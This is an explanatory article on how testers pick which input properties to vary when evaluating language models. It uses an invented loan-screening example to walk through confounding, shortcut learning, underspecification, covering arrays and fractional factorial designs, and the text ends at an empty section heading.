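# How to choose which input variables to vary when testing a language model whose relevant features are unknown

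## Why can a model pass a test and still depend on something nobody tested?

In a behavioral evaluation, a tester judges a language model only by its outputs. The tester gives the model a set of inputs and compares its outputs with some standard, such as the right answer or a human expert's decision. Usually the tester also varies some properties of the inputs to see whether the behavior changes, and keeps other properties fixed. No test can vary every property, so the result depends on which ones the tester chose, and a model can pass even if its behavior depends on a property that nobody varied.

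Take an invented example. A bank wants a language model to screen loan applications and recommend approval or rejection. The bank's tester checks three things: the applicant's income, the applicant's debt, and the name on the form, which should make no difference. The model handles all three as it should. It also responds to the formality of the writing, and the tester has no idea. (Real models can behave like this: in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a casually worded request for a vacation loan met with rejection and a formal request for the same sum with approval.)

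### What a test consists of

We can treat the model under test, the target model, as a function *f* from inputs to behavior. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the loan screener may approve an application on one run and reject the same application on the next. We therefore define *f*(*x*) as the probability that the model approves application *x*.

An input variable, which statisticians call a factor, is a property of the input that a tester can set or measure. Its levels are the values it takes in the test. Debt, for example, might have two levels, low and high. The listed variables here are income, debt and name. Every other property of the text is unlisted, such as its formality, length, spelling and the order in which the applicant gives the facts, and there is no natural end to these properties.

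A test also has a distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind of application appears. The distribution among the bank's real customers may differ from the test's in unlisted properties as well as listed ones.

Suppose these are the true approval rates, averaged over incomes. The name has no influence on them.

| | Formal | Casual | Effect of formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
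| High debt | 55% | 20% | 35 points |
| Both, in equal numbers | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

NIST, the US standards agency, defines an effect in its statistics handbook as how changing the settings of a factor changes the response. The average effect of formality is 20 points, but the effect is 5 points for applicants with low debt and 35 for those with high debt. This is an interaction, which means the effect of one variable depends on the level of another.

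A confounder is a second property that changes along with the one under test and may be the real cause of a difference in the model's output. Testers usually guard against confounders with a counterfactual pair, two inputs meant to differ in only one variable, such as the same application under two names. *CausaLM* (2020) describes a counterfactual text as one where the experimenter intervenes on one concept and holds everything else equal.

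### Three ways to miss formality

The tester now compares applicants from two groups of names, A and B, with equal shares of low and high debt in each group. The result depends on how formality varies in the test inputs, even though the tester is not studying formality.

| What happened to formality | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never named: half of each group's applications are formal | 60% | 60% | No effect of name |
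| Held constant: every application is formal | 70% | 70% | No effect of name |
| Changed together with name: A's are formal, B's casual | 70% | 50% | A 20-point effect of name |

When nobody has named formality as a variable, it varies freely inside the test and its effect is hidden in the average. The tester is right about names but can't see that the 60% approval rate is an average of 70% and 50% at different levels of formality. If the tester runs every application many times, applications with identical income, debt and name will keep showing different approval rates, by more than chance allows. NIST uses the term "lack of fit" for error that arises when an analysis omits an important factor, and notes that repeated runs let an experimenter separate it from random error. These differences show that the tester's list is missing something, but they don't identify what it is.

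When every application in the test is equally formal, the results can't show whether formality affects approval. The tester may have had a good reason to hold it constant, because using one tidy template makes the comparison of names clean. But if most customers type casual applications on a phone, approval in use will be near 50% overall and near 20% for people with high debt, compared with 55% for that high-debt group in the test. The test would also miss any difference in how the model treats the two groups of names that occurs only in casual applications.

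Changing formality together with the name is worse, because it can make the tester confident in a wrong answer. Suppose group A's sample applications came from branch staff and group B's from a phone app. The tester computes the average of *f* over applications with A names, minus the average over applications with B names. That difference equals the effect of the name only if the two sets are alike in everything else that affects *f*. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about reward models, which score responses and help to train other models. If the negative texts in a dataset also have more typos, then comparing the average scores of negative and positive texts also measures the effect of typos, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If the loan screener had favored group B's names by 20 points,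 group B's casual writing would have cancelled the advantage, and the test would have shown 70% for both groups.

Counterfactual pairs should solve this problem, but another language model often writes them. Reber and colleagues found that a model asked to change one attribute of a text also changes others, such as tone, length or grammar. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, nearly always corrected typos whatever the instruction. They therefore have the model rewrite each text twice, for example from positive to negative and then back to positive, and compare the two rewrites instead of using the original. Both rewrites lack the typos, so the typos don't affect the comparison, even if nobody identified them as a confounder. The correction is exact if the side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score without interacting with the attribute under study.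 A rewriter that becomes wordier whenever it makes an application more formal would violate the first condition.

Checking by hand is the alternative. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make small edits to test sentences, each aimed at one linguistic property, then asked people whether each edit was present and the sentence was still fluent. For most kinds of edit, 70 to 90% passed, so a tester who skips the check may be using quite a few faulty edits.

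### What an average score leaves open

Suppose the bank scores its screener by how often it agrees with an experienced loan officer, and they agree on 95% of formal applications and 65% of casual ones. If nine in ten test applications are formal, the score is 92%, which is accurate for that mix. But if six in ten real customers write casually, the screener agrees with the officer on only 77% of their applications.

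NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the broader set of similar questions, and the uncertainty in each has to be calculated differently. For the bank, the broader estimate depends on which applications count as similar. If only formal applications do, adding more of them still won't test how the model handles informal ones. Drawing test applications at random from real customers would help, though only to a degree.

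An average can also look harmless because changes in opposite directions cancel. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite US consumers' complaints about financial firms, each in 36 styles suggesting writers of different age, region, education and social standing. The models were told to preserve every fact. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each complainant should get. On 1,000 complaints held out for the final test, the rate of monetary awards differed by no more than half a percentage point between groups of writers. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time.

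The styles that Priest set out to vary explained little of this. One of the three systems returns probabilities, which let Priest break down the variation between versions of a complaint. The writer's persona accounted for about 1.6% of it, and the choice of language model used for the rewriting accounted for 47%. Few testers would have thought to vary the rewriting model. Some rewrites did alter facts, and two AI auditors flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. But with the flagged rewrites removed, decisions disagreed almost as often as before. The systems did respond to substance, since deliberate changes to the facts moved their decisions at least 49 times as much as the largest style gap.

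Comparing two models by their scores has the same weakness. Rawal and Toneva (2024), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, found that gaps in accuracy and rates of agreement often don't show whether two models ignore the same changes to their input, such as a typo or a synonym. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues more generally that any evaluation can reach only a finite set of interactions, so it cannot distinguish two models that produce the same distribution of results over that set, however much they differ outside it. Passing the bank's test therefore only places the screener in a class of models, some of which reject people for writing casually.

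### Shortcuts and underspecification

Machine learning researchers described this problem before today's chatbots existed, mostly in image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No number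 of additional pictures with the same layout can distinguish these rules. This is the same confounding the loan tester faced, but here it is in the training data as well as the test.

Other cases seem to involve a variable that nobody had named. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues also recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to tell colors apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

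Larger language models have this problem too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that several, including GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, had learned to associate sentence structure with subject matter. A model shows this association when it still gives the expected answer after the experimenters garble a question or replace its words with their opposites.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that two models with the same training often have different defects, which shortcuts alone don't explain. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data, and chance then determines which one it returns.

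Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can only be used to estimate that difference, which is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%.

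The same thing happened in trained networks:

- Fifty image classifiers, identical except for the random seed used in training, all scored about 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and the standard score did not predict which classifiers would cope.
- A hundred versions of a sentence-similarity scorer built on BERT, an early language model, had nearly equal test scores, from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how closely each version's association of professions with women or men tracked real employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

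This is a problem for the bank because what the tester learns about one version of the screener may not hold for the next, even if both get the same score.

A recent medical study has a result very close to the loan example. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five language models whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. The physicians' majority view counted as the correct answer. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%, so a test using only those descriptions would have rated them about equal. When the researchers made the patient's language more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model with the lowest original accuracy of the five, never lost more than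 3.62 points.

The rewriting may also have changed the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. In these cases, averaged over all the changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8. An unchanged majority answer doesn't prove that two descriptions are medically equivalent. All five models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are no guide to current systems. But they do show that the models' scores on unaltered cases revealed little about how they would do on the rewritten ones.

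### Finding variables and testing them

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test: comparing subgroups of a dataset, shifting the whole dataset in a chosen way, and modifying single inputs to see whether the output changes. All of them start with a feature that someone has already thought of, so finding candidate variables is a separate task from testing them.

Testing a known variable is better understood than finding which variables to test, because it can draw on a long tradition of experimental design. Finding them is harder, and a list borrowed from another task may not fit. Otmakhova and colleagues found that the edits that caused errors in recognizing names of people and places were almost entirely different from those that caused errors in working out what a pronoun refers to. The tester's intuition is also limited. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes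 to gender and writing style shifted the treatment advice of language models more than that of clinicians, while replacing a patient's text with a machine-written summary shifted the clinicians' advice but not the models'.

Finding candidate variables and testing them are both necessary. Someone at the bank who reads through rejected applications and notices that many are informal has found a candidate. But those applications may also be shorter, or come from people with more debt, and only a controlled comparison can show which of these differences affect the model's decision. An experiment that varied only income, debt and name, however careful, would not have identified formality as a candidate.

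## What does combinatorial testing cover once the variables are listed?

The listed variables can interact, as debt and formality do in the loan example, so testing each one alone isn't enough. But trying every combination soon takes too many tests, since ten variables with two levels each give 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, picks a much smaller set of tests that still contains every combination of levels for any two listed variables, or for any three or more if the tester can run more tests.

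### Where the list comes from

Software testers call the list an input parameter model. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of parameters (the input variables), a finite set of values for each (the levels), and any constraints (rules that forbid some combinations). Its example is a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 36 combinations. One rule forbids Internet Explorer on Linux over a local network, whichever database is used, so it removes two combinations and leaves 34. Nine tests cover every allowed pair of values. The bank would need constraints too, because an applicant with no debts can't have missed a debt payment.

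For ordinary software, the list of variables often comes from a specification of what the program accepts. Borazjany, Ghandehari and colleagues (2013) note that the effectiveness of combinatorial testing depends largely on the quality of this list. Many real systems have no specification, and *Reverse Engineering for Input Modeling* describes how to infer one from recorded network traffic for protocols that lack a public one. A language model accepts any text, so testers have to get their variables from a source other than an input specification.

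Linguistics is one source of variables. In CheckList, a framework that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, the tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or recognizing names. The columns are three types of test: simple cases with a known answer, input changes that should not affect the output, and input changes that should move the output in a known direction. The tester still has to think of what to test in each cell.

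FLUKE, the framework that Otmakhova and colleagues used for their small edits, provides a list of 17 kinds of edit. Most are organized by level of language: spelling, punctuation, word formation, sentence structure, meaning, style and dialect. The rest cover old-fashioned wording, names from regions that training data probably underrepresents, and length. A list like this can point a tester to variables they might have skipped. When eight models had to work out what a pronoun refers to, switching a verb from active to passive changed whether the answer was right in 26% of cases on average, compared with 2.5% for changes to punctuation. Otmakhova and colleagues still call their list "by no means exhaustive".

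A tester can also ask a language model to draft the variables and levels, then ask it for further use cases to find interactions and constraints. This takes less expertise than writing the draft unaided, though someone still has to check it.

### How six tests cover ten variables

A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any *t* listed variables appears at least once. *t* is called the strength of the array, and testing with *t* = 2 is called pairwise testing. The smallest interesting case has three variables with two levels each, which could be the bank's original list. Each test below is written as one digit per variable, where 0 means high income, low debt or a group A name, and 1 means the other level.

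| Test | Income | Debt | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | High | Low | Group A |
| 011 | High | High | Group B |
| 101 | Low | Low | Group B |
| 110 | Low | High | Group A |

For any two of the variables, the tests contain all four combinations of values: 00, 01, 10 and 11. This takes at least four tests, because each test contains only one combination for each pair. Testing every combination of all three variables would take eight.

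The saving grows with the list. Suppose the bank now has ten two-level variables, A to J, still without formality. In general, *n* variables with *v* levels each have C(*n*, *t*) × *v*^*t* combinations to cover, where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* variables out of *n*. For pairs of ten two-level variables, that is 45 × 4 = 180. Each test covers 45 of them at once, and six tests are enough for all 180:

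| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this array, the first test sets all ten variables to 0. Across the other five tests, each variable is 1 three times and 0 twice. There are exactly ten ways to arrange that, and each variable gets a different one. Any two variables then take all four combinations of values. The first test gives 00. Two variables that are each 1 in three of the five remaining tests must both be 1 in at least one of them, which gives 11. Since their arrangements differ but have equally many 1s, each variable is 1 in some test where the other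 is 0, which gives 10 and 01.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives a general formula for the size of the smallest pairwise array. For *k* two-level variables, the array has *N* tests, where *N* is the smallest whole number for which C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) ≥ *k* (⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up). Five tests therefore handle up to four variables, six handle up to ten, and seven up to fifteen. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) includes code that builds such arrays for up to 24,310 variables, a number that requires only 18 tests.

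Higher strengths require more tests. Covering every three-way combination of ten two-level variables takes at least 12 tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), reports that 33 tests cover every three-way combination of 34 two-level variables, which have about 17 billion combinations in all. For *n* variables with *v* levels each, the number of tests at strength *t* grows in proportion to *v*^*t* log *n*, so adding variables requires few extra tests, while adding levels or raising *t* requires many. Covering all three-way combinations of ten four-level variables takes 151 tests with a covering array and more than 900 with random selection.

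Testers can also measure the coverage of existing tests by dividing the number of *t*-way combinations that appear in them by the number that the list allows. A covering array scores 100% by definition. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues apply this measure to the common practice of starting from a standard case and changing one variable at a time. With two-level variables, this practice covers only 75% of two-way combinations, however long the list, because no test changes two variables together. For ten variables, it uses 11 tests to reach 75%, while six tests chosen for pairwise coverage could reach 100%. FLUKE also applies its edits separately, so a model that handles dialect and negation individually but fails when a sentence has both would pass. The missing combinations may matter little in practice, since a study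 of five programs with 128 planted faults found that changing one variable at a time detected as many faults as pairwise testing.

### Do most failures involve only a few variables?

A pairwise array is only guaranteed to reach failures that depend on one or two variables. The case for thinking this is usually enough comes from records of software failures. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's guide brings together six studies and gives the percentage of failures that a given number of variables, or fewer, could trigger:

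| System | 1 variable | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Variables needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 5 |

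No failure took more than six variables to trigger, but pairwise testing could have missed 3% to 47% of failures, depending on the system. The collision-avoidance figures deserve less weight because, as Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, researchers planted those faults, while the faults in the other five systems occurred naturally.

These records also have a selection problem. Apart from the planted failures, they include only failures that someone noticed and traced to a cause. A failure that needs eight variables at particular levels will occur rarely and be hard to trace, so the records may well underrepresent it. Kuhn and colleagues call the data "certainly not conclusive" and suggest that as developers fix the easier faults, the remaining ones may involve more variables.

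It's doubtful that the percentages carry over to language models. Ordinary software may show this pattern because programmers write explicit conditions, such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300", that usually involve few variables. Of 7,685 conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 94% involved at most two. No programmer wrote conditions about debt or formality into a language model. A few properties of the input may still account for most of the model's failures, but that would need separate evidence.

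Random outputs weaken the guarantee too. In ordinary software a bad combination normally fails every time, so testing it once is enough. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, point out that this may not hold for machine learning models. Suppose a certain pair of levels makes the loan screener decide wrongly on 20% of runs. One run will miss the problem 80% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Running the six-test array 14 times takes 84 runs, still far fewer than 1,024. But the screener probably makes some mistakes on every kind of application, so one wrong decision doesn't show that a particular pair caused it. To show that, the tester has to estimate the size of the pair's effect, which covering arrays aren't designed to do.

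Coverage also depends on how the tester divides each variable into levels. Formality, unlike operating system, is a matter of degree, so the tester has to choose a few levels to represent it. Suppose the screener reacts badly to text-message abbreviations, but the tester's "casual" applications contain contractions and no abbreviations. The tester will count the casual level as covered without having tested abbreviations.

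### Combinatorial tests of language models

In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2023) treated each replaceable word in a sentence as a variable and its synonyms as the values. A question with three such words and three choices for each has 27 versions, but nine of them are enough to cover every pair of choices. They applied the method to T5 and LLaMA, two early language models, using questions from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Such a set of versions, called a covering array, supplies inputs but no correct answers, so they assumed that the synonyms preserved the meaning and reused the original answer. This is risky because few synonyms fit every context. Leithner, Kampel and Garn (2025) built the method into a public framework, *KomMKonLLM*, whose example data include outputs from six models, among them Llama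 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

The order of answers in a multiple-choice question is an easier variable to control, because reordering them doesn't change the content. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. Four options have 24 possible orders. The researchers used six, chosen so that any three of the options appear in every possible order relative to each other. They counted a question as a failure if the model picked a different option from its original choice in any of the six versions, whether or not the original choice was correct.

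In marketing, the model got 88% of the original questions right but changed its answer at least once on 21% of them. In philosophy it changed its answer on 50%, and in algebra, where it originally got only 21% right, on 98%. For four of the subjects, the researchers also ran all 23 alternative orders. The six chosen orders changed the model's answer on 78% to 100% of the questions where the full set did, including 63 of 70 in business ethics.

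The order of the options may not explain all of these changes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt, and suggest that future test sets include each combination more than once. Without repeated runs of the original question, we can't tell how much of marketing's 21% comes from reordering rather than random variation. The comparison with the full set has the same problem, because 23 versions give the model more chances to change its answer at random than six do.

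*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) comes closest to testing whether small combinations are enough. Its program measures a model's accuracy under one or two kinds of change to the input and predicts its accuracy under three or four. If the changes acted independently, a model that is right 90% of the time under one change and 80% under another would be right 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8) under both. Because changes often interact, the program trains a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, on the results for one and two changes instead of multiplying accuracies.

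The researchers tested five tasks, four of which involved images. In the fifth, RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. The researchers replaced words with synonyms, added typos and changed contractions, making zero to five edits of each kind, for a total of 216 settings. The program ran the 91 settings with at most two kinds of edit and predicted the results for the 125 with all three, which cut the number of model runs by 58%. The error in estimated overall accuracy was below 7% on all five tasks, and the language task was one of the more predictable.

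This is some evidence that interactions among three or four variables add little that is new, at least for these edits. But the predictions are about accuracy averaged over 1,000 pairs of questions, so they may miss individual questions that fail only when all three edits occur together. Some combinations of edits may also have been easy to predict because they had little effect on the model. The user also has to supply the list of changes, since Arif and colleagues say the program is for exploring a given family of changes, not for discovering new ones.

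### A variable that isn't on the list

Now return to the four tests for income, debt and name. The tester writes all four applications from one tidy template, so a fourth variable, formality, stays at one level throughout:

| Test | Income | Debt | Name | Formality (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | High | Low | Group A | Formal |
| 011 | High | High | Group B | Formal |
| 101 | Low | Low | Group B | Formal |
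| 110 | Low | High | Group A | Formal |

Suppose the screener wrongly rejects applicants who have high debt and write casually. Pairwise testing should catch this failure, since it involves only two variables. All 12 pairs of levels of the three listed variables appear in the tests, so coverage is 100%. But every application is written formally, so no test combines high debt with casual writing. Raising the strength doesn't help, because the applications would still be formal even if the tester ran all eight combinations of income, debt and name a thousand times each.

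If the tester adds formality to the list and measures the same four tests again, coverage falls to 75%, because the tests cover only 18 of the 24 pairs now possible. All six missing pairs involve casual writing, and covering them takes only one more test. If a fourth digit in the code is 0 for formal writing and 1 for casual, the five tests 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 cover every pair of the four variables. Two of these tests combine high debt with casual writing, so they would have reached the failure if the tester had known to list formality.

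Cody and colleagues ran into the same limit with images. They trained a network to read upright handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 17% on digits rotated by 90 degrees. They described each image by four variables: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and which of 25 regions the image fell into after a second network compressed it into a few numbers. As they increased the rotation, the share of pairs of levels from the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose from zero to 28%, so the loss of coverage tracked the loss of accuracy. In early experiments without the region variable, coverage did not correlate with error. Rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or ink density, so the other three variables barely changed.

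Coverage can still be a good guide when the list of variables is adequate. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets for eight open-source programs and found that the share of combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults. But the researchers could list those programs' parameters and values, which someone testing a language model can't do completely.

A partial remedy is to randomize whatever isn't on the list. The bank's tester could start each test from a different real application instead of filling in one template, then remove the name and financial details and insert the levels the covering array specifies. Formality, length, spelling and other unlisted features would then vary as they do among customers. Otmakhova and colleagues do this on a small scale, giving their rewriting model randomly chosen countries and made-up words so that its edits don't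 all look alike.

How well this works depends on how common the unlisted property is. Two of the bank's four tests use applicants with high debt. If 60% of customers write casually, there is an 84% chance that at least one of those two applications will be casual. If only 5% do, the chance is about 10%, and the tester would have to go through the array 30 times, with fresh applications each time, to raise it to 95%. A property that never occurs in the bank's archive won't occur in the tests. Even if the screener rejects a casually written application from someone with high debt, formality is only one of many possible explanations.

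## How do factorial experiments show which listed variables matter?

A tester can run a factorial experiment to measure how much each listed variable changes the model's behavior. The tester varies several variables at once in a balanced pattern, so the same runs can be used to calculate a separate effect for each variable. Like a covering array, a factorial experiment covers only the variables on the tester's list, so suppose the bank's tester has now thought of formality and added it to the list.

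### Calculating an effect

A full factorial experiment runs every combination of levels. Debt and formality have four combinations, with the same approval rates as before: 85% (low debt, formal), 80% (low debt, casual), 55% (high debt, formal) and 20% (high debt, casual). In *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, Box and Hunter (1961) code the two levels of each variable as −1 and +1. A variable's effect is the average result of its +1 runs minus the average result of its −1 runs. With formal writing as +1, the effect of formality is 70% − 50%, or 20 points. With high debt as +1, the effect of debt is 37.5% − 82.5%, or −45 points.

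The tester calculates the interaction the same way, after multiplying the two codes in each run. The product is +1 for high debt with formal writing and for low debt with casual writing, and −1 for the other two combinations. The +1 runs average 67.5% and the −1 runs average 52.5%, so the interaction is 15 points. This is half the difference between formality's effect at high debt (35 points) and at low debt (5 points).

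A factorial experiment uses every run to estimate every effect, so it needs fewer runs than changing one variable at a time. If σ² is the variance of a single result and *N* is the number of runs, each estimated effect has variance 4σ²/*N*, however many variables the experiment includes. Suppose the tester wants to measure the effects of seven variables with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points each, and approval is near 50%. A balanced factorial experiment needs 1,600 applications. Changing one variable at a time needs 800 for the standard case and 800 for each of the seven changes, or 6,400 in total.

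### Seven variables in eight runs

Seven two-level variables have 128 combinations. Testing all of them is easy if a program fills in the templates, but it takes a lot of labor if a person has to write and check each version, or a lot of compute if each run scores the model on a whole benchmark. A fractional factorial design tests only some of the combinations.

Box and Hunter construct a design that screens seven variables in eight runs. It starts with all eight combinations of three variables, A, B and C. The other four variables get their levels by multiplication: D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC. In the bank's version below, a plus sign means high debt, formal writing, high income, a name from the second group, a long text, some spelling mistakes, and income stated before debt. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only debt and formality affect the screener.

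| Run | A: debt | B: formality | C: income | D: name | E: length | F: spelling | G: order | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 80% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 20% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 85% |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 55% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 80% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 20% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 85% |
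| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 55% |

The estimates for debt (−45 points) and formality (20 points) are right, as are the zeros for income, length, spelling and order. But the estimate for name is 15 points, and it should be zero because names have no effect on the screener. Runs 1, 4, 5 and 8, which have a plus for name, average 67.5%, while the other four average 52.5%.

Those 15 points are the interaction between debt and formality. Since D = AB, the name column is identical to the column the tester would use to calculate that interaction. Statisticians call two effects aliases when a design can't separate them. If we ignore interactions among three or more variables, the estimate for D is the sum D + AB + CG + EF. Each of the seven estimates includes three two-variable interactions, which accounts for all 21 pairs of variables.

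Sending more applications through the same eight runs doesn't help. Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) prove a general version of this in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*. If some combination of nuisance variables and their interactions exactly reproduces the pattern of a variable under study, two different sets of true effects generate the same data, and no later analysis can distinguish them.

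The tester can fix this by running eight more tests with every sign reversed. Reversing both debt and formality leaves their product unchanged, but the name now has the opposite sign, so its estimated effect is −15 points. The average of the two estimates is zero, the true effect of the name. Half the difference between them is 15 points, the sum of the interactions AB, CG and EF, which the tester still can't separate from one another. The tester could instead reverse only the name in the second set, which would separate the name's effect, and its interactions with each of the other variables, from everything else except interactions of three or more variables.

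Box and Hunter grade designs by how badly they mix effects. In a resolution III design, like the one above, the effects of single variables are aliased with two-way interactions. A resolution IV design avoids this but mixes two-way interactions with one another. A resolution V design separates all single-variable effects and two-way interactions from one another, if interactions of three or more variables are negligible. With five variables, this takes 16 runs, half of the 32 combinations.

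Two recent experiments on training small language models used this 16-run design. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) cautions that a small measured effect could be the sum of two large effects with opposite signs that mostly cancel. Noise can also mislead, as Chavarro Polania (2026) found in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*. One of five training settings seemed to matter in a pilot with a single two-minute run per combination. With five runs per combination and longer training, its effect was indistinguishable from zero, while the other four settings still had detectable effects.

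### Assuming that few variables matter

These shortcuts assume that most of the listed variables have little or no effect, which is called effect sparsity. Box and Hunter recommend fractional designs for "screening" a long list when only a few variables are likely to matter. If only a few do matter, the tester loses little by omitting most combinations. The eight-run design still includes all four combinations of any two of its seven variables, twice each. Another of Box and Hunter's designs tests 16 variables in 32 runs and includes every combination of any three.

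Even if the bank's tester assumes sparsity, the eight results fit "debt, formality and their interaction" exactly as well as "debt, formality and name". The tester needs more runs or outside knowledge to choose between them.

Box and Hunter also expect interactions among three or more variables to be small in many experiments, partly because results usually change smoothly as a continuous variable such as temperature changes. They advise treating this as a tentative assumption and checking it as results come in. This advice seems especially apt for language models, because nobody has a physical theory of how the effects of dialect and length should combine.

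### Testing variables in groups

If the list has dozens of variables, the tester can first test them in groups. Morris (2006), in *An Overview of Group Factor Screening*, traces this idea to Dorfman's 1943 work on blood testing, which Watson adapted to experiments in 1961. In Dorfman's method, a laboratory mixes blood from many people and tests individuals only if the mixture is positive. Vine (2004), in *Two-Stage Group Screening*, applies the idea to product experiments. In the first stage, the tester treats each group as a single variable. In the second, the tester examines the individual variables in the groups that had an effect.

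*Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) describes sequential bifurcation, which repeatedly splits groups of variables in two. The tester first compares a run with every variable at its low level to one with every variable at its high level. If the results differ, a third run sets only half of the variables high, which shows whether the effect comes from that half, the other half or both. The tester then splits each half that has an effect. If exactly one of 64 variables has an effect, eight settings are enough to find it, but a model with random outputs needs many runs at each setting.

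However, if one variable in a group raises approval and another lowers it by the same amount, the group seems to have no effect. To avoid this, the tester has to know in advance which level of each variable favors approval.

Interactions can also hide a group's effect. Suppose debt is in the first group and formality in the second, with low debt and formal writing as the favorable levels. The all-unfavorable run gives 20% approval and the all-favorable run gives 85%. A run with only the first group favorable gives 80%, so the second group seems to add just 5 points, and the tester may discard it. *Design of Experiments for Screening* includes a check for this, which adds the mirror image of each run, with every level reversed. Here the mirror image has high debt and formal writing and gives 55%. The second group therefore adds 35 points when the first is unfavorable, compared with 5 when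 it is favorable, which shows that the groups interact.

### A screening experiment on prompts

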